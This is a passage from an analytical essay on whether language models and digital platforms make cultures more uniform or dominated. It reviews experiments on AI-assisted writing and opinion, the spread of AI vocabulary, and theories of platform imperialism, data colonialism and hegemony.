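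This is strong evidence that writing with a biased assistant can change opinions, at least for a short time. Dolan reports that the researchers did not measure whether the change lasted. Mor Naaman co-wrote all three studies, including the comparison of Indians and Americans, so a replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence considerably. Reading AI text may have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, those who saw an AI summary above their search results reported views closer to the summary's than those who saw none.

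These experiments used assistants or summaries that took a side. An ordinary assistant may be more likely to move people toward the middle. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini as they wished. Those who had the model write much of the essay were nearly 70 percent more likely to stay neutral. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so those who relied on it most may have been people without a firm opinion.

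Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the drafts using a human expert's feedback, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and went in different directions. The models' changes were larger and moved all the essays in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In one grammar-only revision, a student's conclusion that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars lost its doubt and became a claim that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

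None of these experiments had people use an ordinary American model to write about a topic on which their society disagrees with it. An example would be Pakistanis writing about divorce. The value surveys suggest that the model would lean toward accepting divorce, but it is unknown whether its users would follow.

### How much published writing models now touch

More than a billion people use language models each week, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, and researchers have tried to estimate how much of what the public reads comes from these models. One method tracks words that models overuse. Suppose a word has long appeared in 1 abstract in 100 and suddenly appears in 8. If nothing else explains the jump, at least 7 abstracts in 100 were written or edited with a model, and the share is higher if people also used models on abstracts that don't contain the word.

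*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5 percent of those from 2024. The minimum varied by country, field and journal, and reached 40 percent in some groups. Differences between groups are harder to interpret than the total, because authors who recognize the telltale words can delete them.

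Outside science, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the share of model-assisted text in United Nations press releases rose from 3.1 percent at the start of 2023 to 13.7 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Among UN country teams, the share was 11 to 14 percent in most regions and about 20 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures suggest that regional differences in official writing were modest, but UN staff are a poor guide to how most people in those countries write.

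Attitudes differ more between countries. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 28 percent of Japanese. In their own experiment, 97 percent of the Japanese and 64 percent of the Americans asked for both drafts. One American who declined wrote that doing it alone "feels more genuine." In these samples, Americans were more reluctant than Japanese to use AI models, though the United States makes most of the leading ones.

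The estimates for abstracts and press releases do not identify which model people used, so they cannot show whether writers in Brazil or Indonesia have switched from American to Chinese models, or whether switching would change their writing style.

### Words that spread after ChatGPT

Models overuse similar words in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each of 34 languages and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, compared with 16 of the journalists' endings. It overused verbs with that meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, and words for "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18.

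Juzek then counted the 20 most overused words of each language in actual news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 percent more common on average, while comparison words that the model did not overuse became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages, with the largest gain in Romanian, and fell in eight. This is good evidence that AI phrasing has reached newsrooms in many languages besides English. But the increase may only reflect editors pasting in or lightly revising a model's text, and the words are more typical of chatbots than of any country.

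Speech is better evidence than writing of a change in people's own habits. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined more than 800,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. They tracked the share of episodes containing "delve," a word that early ChatGPT used often. To estimate how that share would have changed without ChatGPT, they combined the trends of other words whose use had followed the same path before its release.

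In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, then fell to 15 percent below it. In a general sample of podcasts, it rose to only 9 percent above the estimate, then fell to 35 percent below. The decline began around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o to free users and the public came to see the word as a sign of AI. The increases in other words ChatGPT favors, such as "boast," "meticulous" and "showcase," lasted. So ChatGPT did change how some people talk, but the rise of "delve," the most famous example, was temporary.

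Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup." After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. The experiment shows that people pick up a machine's vocabulary without copying and pasting, but it doesn't show that the habit lasts beyond the session. People also adopt each other's words in much the same way.

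### Whether writing has become more uniform

New words make writing uniform only if old alternatives decline. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release.

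The timing fits an effect of AI, but the causal evidence is uneven. Variety among the abstracts was already declining before ChatGPT and fell faster afterward. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of text that a detector attributed to AI predicted later falls in variety. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for the news articles. The Reddit test estimated about 40 parameters from about 60 usable months of data, which leaves much room for a chance fit.

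Their experiment is more convincing. They had three models polish texts written before ChatGPT, and the variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and collection. Most of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the originals, so the content survived by this measure. Abdulhai and colleagues found larger changes of meaning, but the two results may be compatible, because the similarity score for a whole text can stay high even when the last sentence, which holds the writer's conclusion, changes.

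Text length can distort measurements of how similar texts are. Fengming Liu had reported that conservatives' comments in Reddit political forums became more alike after ChatGPT. Liu and Shu (2026) reexamined the same six million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 long comments to ten words and, separately, to 150 words. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference eight times the effect reported in the original study.

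Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then held steady, so their similarity score fell and then stopped falling. The original analysis attributed the end of the decline to AI. With length held constant, Liu and Shu found no convergence specific to conservatives. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, technical answers had seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, but this too was explained by a change in their length.

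The criticism applies mainly to comparisons over time. Liu and Shu judged that experiments like the one Agarwal and colleagues ran were at little risk, and the minimum word count kept those essays at similar lengths. They also reanalyzed 293 short stories from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser and still found that writers who saw one idea from AI produced more similar stories. Sourati and colleagues did not use similarity scores to measure their trends, so the criticism does not apply directly to those trends.

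Other comparisons over time give mixed results. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to 2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no such change in how people approached the problems. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) found no sign that AI-influenced abstracts used a smaller vocabulary, and some sign of a richer one. This does not contradict Sourati and colleagues, because texts can use more words and still resemble each other in sentence length and tone.

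*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) comes closest to testing Agarwal and colleagues' result outside the laboratory. It examines whether a program can infer academic authors' native languages from their English. The traces of those languages were weaker in texts written after language models arrived. When a single model rewrote all the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than they had between the two periods. The study treats this larger decline as an upper limit on the effect of language models, because some authors do not use a model and others probably use one only for parts of a text. The decline between the periods could also have other causes, such as editing services or better schooling in English.

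### The 2026 review of homogenization

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) drew much of this research together in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that language models are narrowing how people write, see the world and reason, and they combine experimental results with predictions that go much further.

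| Subject | Measured in experiments | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Texts that a model polishes vary less and reveal less about their authors | People's own styles grow more alike |
| Perspective | People who write with a biased assistant move toward its opinion shortly afterward | Millions of users come to share views and memories |
| Reasoning | People who get ideas from ChatGPT produce more detailed ideas that resemble one another's | Culturally distinct ways of reasoning fade |

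Much of the review's other evidence concerns the models alone. It cites studies in which models wrote entire college admission essays that resembled one another, and in which GPT-3.5 answered value questions with far less variation than people do. Uniformity in what models write does not guarantee that their users will become uniform.

The gap between claims and evidence is widest for reasoning. The review describes research showing that children of the Menominee, a Native American people, tend to group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. This is a good example of what might be lost, but the review offers no evidence that chatbots have changed how either group sorts animals. Its suggestion that the world's ways of thinking may already be turning Western relies on a magazine essay. In Jackson and Medvedev's survey data, by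 contrast, countries' values grew further apart over four decades.

Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking, and that a shared standard can help people coordinate and reduce prejudice against dialects. Their prediction depends on a loop in which people pick up the models' habits and later models are trained on what those people write. Each step is plausible, since people adopt chatbots' words and developers train on new web text. Nobody has measured the strength of the whole loop, and the rise and fall of "delve" shows that people can also react against the models' habits.

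### What would show a lasting change

*Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI might alter meanings, sorts the evidence into levels. Most studies are at the lowest level, changes in how often people use particular words, and a word can become more common without changing its meaning. Evidence for the third level comes only from experiments within a single session, and the paper finds none for the fourth. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) adds that a claim of lost diversity requires evidence that people themselves use fewer of the competing alternatives. If Indians began to write "I hope this email finds you well" but used their older greetings as often as before, they would have gained a phrase without losing diversity.

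A convincing trial would last at least a year. An Indian company could give a writing assistant to half of its teams, chosen at random, and later ask everyone to write letters without it. If the assisted teams' unaided letters had moved closer to American ones, the assistant would have changed how people write on their own. A third set of teams, with an assistant trained mainly on Indian English, would show whether the effect depends on the model being American. Researchers could also ask questions from the World Values Survey before and after the trial to learn whether beliefs had changed.

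Even that would not show that a change had spread beyond the people who used the tool. To show that, researchers would need to find the new habits among colleagues who had declined the assistant, or among children learning to write from their parents and teachers. A long enough interruption of service could help, but Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline there for only about four weeks in 2023, which is probably too short to reveal more than a pause in use. Emails, school essays and newspapers from before November 2022 give researchers a good baseline, because they record how people in many countries wrote without these models.

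## Arguments for and against calling platforms and language models culturally dominant

Writers who use the terms "platform imperialism" or "digital colonialism" base their arguments mainly on who owns the technology, who supplies its data and how much its reach resembles earlier forms of rule. They seldom rely on experiments like these.

### Platform imperialism

Jin's *The Construction of Platform Imperialism in the Globalization Era* (2013) applies Schiller's argument to the internet. It defines platform imperialism as "an asymmetrical relationship of interdependence" between the West, above all the United States, and developing countries. Jin's platforms include the search engines, social networks and phone operating systems through which people read, buy or post. While Hollywood gained influence by selling films abroad, platform companies gain it through patents and copyrights, and through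 the commercial values that their designers build into services people use all day.

Jin's main evidence is a list of the 100 most visited websites in late 2012. American companies owned 48 of them, and the other 52 belonged to 16 other countries. But many of those 52 were local versions of American services, such as Google India. When he sorted the sites by origin, the American share rose to 72 percent, and he concluded that one country controlled about three quarters of the top internet market.

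The list counts Google at least eleven times, because each national edition has its own entry. If the 24 sites that Jin reclassified are all local editions of services already on the list, counting each service once leaves 48 American sites out of 76, or 63 percent. But counting every entry equally also gives Google the same weight as the hundredth site, which understates American reach. Origin and control can also differ. Jin counted Yahoo Japan as American, although its largest shareholder was the Japanese company SoftBank.

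The list records visits, so it is evidence that people used the sites, not just that they were available, but it contains no evidence that users adopted American values. On this point, Jin argues that technology reflects its designers' preferences, which is plausible but needs to be shown for each platform. His list fits Schiller's worry about commercial models better, since most of the sites, including the Chinese ones, relied on advertising.

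Korean successes on Netflix look like a counterexample to platforms' cultural dominance. Jin (2017), in *Digital Platform as a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether platforms that carry Korean popular culture abroad have changed the old one-way flow of culture. Jin (2025), in *Platform Imperialism Theory From the Asian Perspectives*, described how global platforms have enlarged their share of Asian broadcasting, film and music markets. A Korean series can find viewers in Peru while Korean broadcasters lose viewers at home.

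### Digital colonialism and data colonialism

In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) argued that American multinationals control the software, hardware and network connections that countries such as South Africa depend on, and that this control leads to other forms of domination. The companies collect rent and personal data. For instance, a school that uses an American company's laptops and software pays for licenses every year and may give the company a record of what its pupils do.

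A school in Madrid may buy the same products on the same terms, so Kwet needs to explain what makes the South African case colonial. He does so through history, comparing the companies' arrival with the foreign roads and railways of the colonial period. Other writers leave out this history and accept that Spain, itself a former empire, is becoming a "digital colony." Used this way, the term covers nearly every country that buys American software.

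Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make the broadest claim, that companies appropriate human life by turning what people do into data, much as colonial powers appropriated land. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) calls this idea "the most comprehensive perspective" on current developments in data and technology. One of their favorite comparisons is with the Requerimiento, a text that Spanish conquerors read aloud to Indigenous Americans in a language the listeners did not understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the supremacy of the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias see something similar when people click to accept terms and conditions they have no means of understanding.

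Terms of service resemble the Requerimiento in lacking informed consent, but the penalties for refusal differ. Someone who declines the terms loses the use of an app, while a community that refused the Requerimiento faced war. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are describing a new colonialism rather than a literal repeat of the old one. According to *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (Arun, 2025), they see the two as parallel and linked. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, admires their work but thinks the image of extraction is misleading, because oil is already in the ground, while data depends on somebody deciding what to record and which categories to sort people into. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers.

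Her image suits language models well. A word filter that discards pages in African American English takes nothing from the people who speak it, but it helps produce a tool that serves them badly. Mumford's commentary *Data colonialism* similarly criticizes the concept for mainly explaining the taking of a resource and doing too little to address European claims to objectivity.

Data colonialism is a weak basis for a charge of cultural dominance, because taking data from Nigerians does not make them adopt American habits. The two complaints can also conflict, since critics of extraction want communities to be able to withhold their text, while critics of American defaults want models to learn from more of it. Te Hiku Media found one way to satisfy both when Māori speakers recorded their own language for a tool they controlled.

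### Decolonial AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, drew a distinction that avoids some of these problems. Colonialism is the rule of one territory by another, while coloniality is the ranking of people, languages and kinds of knowledge that survives independence. Two of the three worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and the paper was meant partly to help researchers foresee harm, of which it named three forms.

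| Form | Meaning | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic oppression | Automated systems extend the subordination of one group to another | Hate speech detectors label Black American speech toxic |
| Algorithmic exploitation | Companies take unfair advantage of people who are already marginalized | Poorly paid workers label training data in countries with weak labor laws |
| Algorithmic dispossession | Rules concentrate power or assets in few hands | A few rich countries write the guidelines for AI that others then copy |

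Their cases vary in strength. They present the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's work on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 as tests of tools meant for the United States and Britain. But the Kenyan vote came after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, so work on it cannot have been a test for those campaigns. The labeling work is a stronger case because the imbalance is plain. Arun points out that Kenyan workers labeled text to make ChatGPT less violent and racist in the world's dominant languages, although the model is unlikely to be proficient in the workers' own languages.

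Mohamed and colleagues warned against reducing the world to "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. Tomlinson had raised the same difficulty about anyone who claims to defend a culture. The framework of Mohamed and colleagues is most useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular system, such as who labeled its data and who wrote its rules, but it cannot by itself establish that the answers are colonial.

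### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

In *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that critics of technology use a picture of empire closer to *Star Wars* than to history. Empires usually governed cheaply through local middlemen, whom historians call compradors, rather than through smothering control, and they traded as well as plundered, though on unequal terms. He also thinks people under colonial rule could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas users often need a critic to point theirs out. In his view, the word "empire" can rouse people to act but adds little to the analysis.

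His history supports the theory he criticizes in one respect. Schiller's definition was always about a society's own ruling group, which outside interests attract, pressure or bribe. A minister who signs a contract with an American cloud company, or a local firm that resells its services, fits the role of comprador well. Critics who describe only distant owners and helpless users leave out these local intermediaries.

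García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's *Colonialismo digital* (2026) reviews 51 studies that use the term "digital colonialism" and finds three meanings. Some writers use it as a metaphor in which technology companies are the colonizers and their users are the colonized. Others mean a new stage of colonialism with new rulers, often companies, and new territories. A third group means the continuing subordination of the countries that Europe once colonized. The review recommends keeping the term only for the third meaning and using "data extractivism" for the metaphor and "digital coloniality" for the new stage.

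This is sensible, but the continuity with colonialism needs better proof than some studies offer. One study in the review notes that undersea cables around Africa follow the old slave-trade routes. Ships and cables both tend to follow coasts, so a shared route proves little. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in the review, proposes a stricter test of whether Western-style institutions, a colonial language, and Western systems of knowledge and work are replacing existing ones. Researchers could apply that test to a school system before and after it adopts a chatbot. Halpern, in a 2026 commentary, similarly accepts that colonial history shapes today's data systems, but wants scholars to trace how in each place rather than draw broad analogies between empires and platforms.

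In *Data colonialism comes home to the US*, Couldry and Mejias (2025) apply their concept of data colonialism to developments in the American government. If the United States can be both the colonizer and the colonized, the term describes a relation between companies or officials and everyone else. That may be accurate, but the word "colonialism" seemed apt because the concept included a claim about countries, which this use gives up.

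### The "hegemonic viewpoint" and the lock-in argument

Critics of language models make a more direct argument about culture, based on the text used to train the models. In a 2021 paper best known for the phrase "stochastic parrots," Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described how web text comes to represent a narrower range of people at each step. Some people never get online, some of those who do are absent from the sites that developers collect, and filters then remove some of the collected text. They wrote that every step favors "people most likely to hew to a hegemonic viewpoint."

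The later audit of C4 supports the mechanism, although C4's word filter accounted for little of the shortage of African American English. Zuckerman also cites a study in which researchers asked models questions that the text could not settle, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. A model trained on C4 favored Jewish characters over Muslim ones. The gap was smaller for a model trained on *The New York Times*, and a model trained on Al Jazeera showed none. The choice of training text can therefore change a model's prejudices. However, a web page can express more than one viewpoint, and "hegemonic" suggests a unity that a mixture of patents, newspapers and Reddit threads may lack.

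Zuckerman, who studies media at the University of Massachusetts, builds on this to argue that language models make the old outlook much harder to displace. Gramsci's war of position can succeed only because a ruling group has to keep renewing its hegemony, and challengers can win over the teachers and journalists who do that work. Zuckerman thinks language models automate the renewal. Developers train a model on the existing culture, people use it to write, and the next model learns from what they wrote. Challengers have no teacher or editor to win over at that step.

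He adds that what models lack is hard to see. A Kashmiri colleague uses ChatGPT to suggest openings for stories. It does well when the character is a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies details that could belong to any poor country. An American reader might not notice anything missing, whereas a censored page leaves a visible gap.

Zuckerman's evidence that the outlook is hard to change is mostly the case of Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, wanted it to agree with him. Zuckerman cites a study that asked five models to judge pairs of opposing statements, such as that the earth is 6,000 years old or billions of years old. Grok agreed with the others on nearly everything. But models may agree about the age of the earth because they have the right answer, so this test mixes knowledge with ideology. Grok and Google's Gemini differed widely when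 Buyl and colleagues asked about political figures, so a developer can probably change some of a model's opinions, even if the lean toward self-expression has so far appeared regardless of which company made the model.

Nobody has measured how strong the loop is, and Zuckerman himself calls lock-in likely but not certain. He hopes for a conversation between today's large models and smaller ones that language communities build from text they choose.

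### Whose outlook it is

Zuckerman's account also invites the objection that a model reflects no nation, because people who write online are wealthier and better educated than most of their compatriots. The churchgoing Texan of the value surveys has little reason to see her country in a model trained on their writing. Zuckerman counts himself among these writers, and his blog supplied about 400,000 tokens to C4, roughly one in every 390,000.

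This is a good reply to the claim that models impose "American values." It is a weaker objection to Gramsci's theory, which begins with classes, and barely affects Young's, which concerns groups within a society. It does expose a gap in Zuckerman's use of Gramsci, because the outlook in the training text belongs to bloggers, academics and Wikipedia editors, while Musk and the other owners hold the economic power. Gramsci expected the dominant group's view to become common sense. If the owners have to work against their own model's outlook, either the educated minority is the ruling group, which is doubtful, or the model reproduces a culture that its owners profit from but do not share. Young's account allows for the second possibility because it does not require the people who run a system to intend its norms.

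A related objection is that platforms and language models also come from outside the United States. Calzati's *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* (2020) uses China as its main case against Couldry and Mejias's theory, which Calzati thinks treats colonialism as having a fixed essence. The theory of a single center is out of date, since China has its own search engines, online shops and language models, and was already second on Jin's list with 18 sites.

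Even with two centers of AI development, the United States and China, most countries still depend on foreign models. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries would have to bargain with whichever of the two supplied most of their AI, and become its economic dependents. A country that switches from an American model to a Chinese one also takes on new limits, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

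Relying on local makers is a better escape, but Slobodian explains that many critics hesitate to recommend it because authoritarian governments have built the most effective barriers around national internets. A local elite can also take over a national system as easily as a foreign company can. His title refers to the 1955 conference at Bandung, Indonesia, where Asian and African states sought a path between the Cold War blocs. He sees a modern version of that effort in Brazil's attempts to enforce its laws on Musk's network X and to build data centers at home.

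### Users who choose, steer and switch

Slobodian thinks the literature on data colonialism ignores pleasure. People use these services because they save time and give access to a vast amount of human creativity, and he asks what follows if users "don't want to be liberated." He adds that more than half of Americans own a share of the technology companies, often through pension funds, so they benefit from the companies' power as well as being subject to it.

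The point about shares applies less well in other countries. A pension fund in Boston gains when Google earns more in Nairobi, but most users in Nairobi have no such fund. The point about pleasure is stronger, but it counts against only some of the theories, because Gramsci expected people to consent and Boyd-Barrett's definition does not refer to audiences' enjoyment.

A more practical question is whether users can escape what they do not want. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends who stay. Leaving a chatbot is easier, but the alternatives lean much the same way on values, so switching helps less. Steering a model has mixed results. Naming a culture greatly changed ChatGPT's lists of holidays and songs, yet several models that Luther and Brown told to answer as a French person came out closer to Americans. Users also have to notice a slant before they can correct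 it, but most people who wrote with a deliberately biased assistant thought its suggestions were balanced.

These difficulties show that choice is a weaker protection than it sounds, but not that users are captive. A person who asks for ten Jordanian songs will usually get them.

### Models as a technology like print

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. It argues that people are wrong to imagine a model as an intelligent agent with its own outlook. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters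 the model learned from.

Such technologies work by simplifying. A price sums up countless facts about production and demand in one number, leaving most of them out, and a model likewise compresses an enormous body of text. Because developers train it to do well on average, it is more accurate about what is common in that text than about what is rare. Farrell and colleagues accept that this could make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. They also see the opposite possibility, that models could expose people to other ways of life, as John Stuart Mill thought trade did. Developers might build groups of models with different perspectives and have them debate one another.

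Models that now carry out long tasks with little supervision are less like library catalogs than the models of early 2025 were. But a model can pass on culture whether or not it is also an agent, so this part of the argument still holds.

The view is a weaker objection to the charge of dominance than it first appears. Print helped some languages become national standards while others lost ground. Farrell and Shalizi themselves make the connection with power in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), using the grain market of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good wheat with poor wheat until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers found it hard to organize against a system that looked merely technical.

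A model's default answer is a simplification in which somebody decided what to keep. That decision favors some people over others but looks like a technical matter. The comparison with print weakens Zuckerman's claim of lock-in, because societies later introduced editors, libel laws and other checks on older technologies, though this took sustained political effort. Ownership also matters, because thousands of printers could each choose what to publish, while a few companies make the leading models. Farrell and Shalizi think control will become less concentrated if small, cheap models come to handle most tasks.

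### Local majorities and universal rights

Replacing a foreign default with a local one can still leave a country's minorities dominated by its majority. A chatbot tuned to Indian opinion, for example, may answer a question about the year's most important festival with Diwali and leave a Muslim or Christian Indian to ask for Eid or Christmas. In Young's terms, the minority is still treated as the special case, even though the default is no longer American.

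Rights raise a harder problem, because a model that matched majority opinion on homosexuality in Jordan would give a gay Jordanian worse advice. Defenders of universal rights say some rights hold whatever the majority thinks, so a model that upholds them is not imposing a foreign preference. They can point out that some drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights came from outside the West. Hansa Mehta of India, for example, had "all men" changed to "all human beings."

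Skeptics reply that a dominant culture calls its own standards "universal," as Young argued. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that the declaration might express only the values of western Europe and America. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote, and most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because they were still under colonial rule.

History cannot settle the matter, because a right may be valid whoever first wrote it down, and a vote by governments would not show what their citizens thought. But the objection from rights also justifies less than its defenders sometimes imply. It may justify a model's refusal to endorse the persecution of gay people, but it does not justify brisk emails, American spelling or a preference for independence over obedience in children, which make up much of the lean that researchers have measured. It also does not settle whether abortion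 is justifiable, a question on which democracies with strong protections for rights disagree.

A developer can treat reporting opinion and giving advice as separate tasks. If a user asks what most Jordanians think, the model should report it accurately. If a Jordanian asks for advice, the model can describe the law and how relatives are likely to react without adopting the majority's judgment. This avoids some conflicts but not all, because somebody still has to decide which questions concern rights, and at present the companies decide.

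### Four definitions and two cases

Applying each definition to a particular service in a particular place makes the disagreement about terms easier to manage. The table does this for Netflix in the Netherlands and ChatGPT in Jordan, two cases for which earlier studies supply some evidence.

| Condition | Netflix in the Netherlands | ChatGPT in Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Gramsci: people accept the arrangement without force | Met: members pay and can cancel | Met: people choose to use it |
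| Gramsci: a ruling group's outlook becomes common sense | Unknown: nobody has compared viewers with similar people who lack the service | Unknown: nobody has followed Jordanian users over time |
| Schiller: outside interests attract or press the country's ruling group | Unknown: Washington has long pressed governments to open film markets, but its part in this case is unclear | Unknown |
| Schiller: institutions come to match those of the center | Unmet so far: Dutch broadcasters continue, and European law sets quotas for Netflix | Unknown: the answer depends on schools, offices and newsrooms |
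| Boyd-Barrett: heavy outside pressure on media ownership, distribution or content | Met for subscription streaming, where three American companies lead in Europe | Met only if a chatbot counts as one of a country's media |
| Boyd-Barrett: no comparable influence in return | Met: even in the Netherlands, Dutch titles are 0.2 percent of the minutes on offer | Met: no Jordanian model has a comparable following in the United States |
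| Young: one group's experience serves as the norm | Unknown: American series are popular, but that does not make them the norm | Met in tests, where American answers appear when nobody names a country |
| Young: other groups become the special case | Unmet: Netflix groups members by taste and not by country | Met: users may have to name their country to get a local answer |

Boyd-Barrett's definition fits the streaming service best because it concerns ownership and trade and does not depend on what viewers think. Young's fits the chatbot best because it concerns what a system treats as normal. To fill the unknown entries under Gramsci, researchers need to study users' beliefs over several years. For those under Schiller, they need contracts, lobbying records and interviews with officials, which audience research does not provide.

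Some entries change with the country. South Korea's success on Netflix gives it real influence in return over content, though not over ownership. For the chatbot in Texas, Schiller's and Boyd-Barrett's definitions don't apply because no foreign power is involved. Young's still applies to the churchgoing Texan because the model's answers present her views on abortion as the ones that need explaining.
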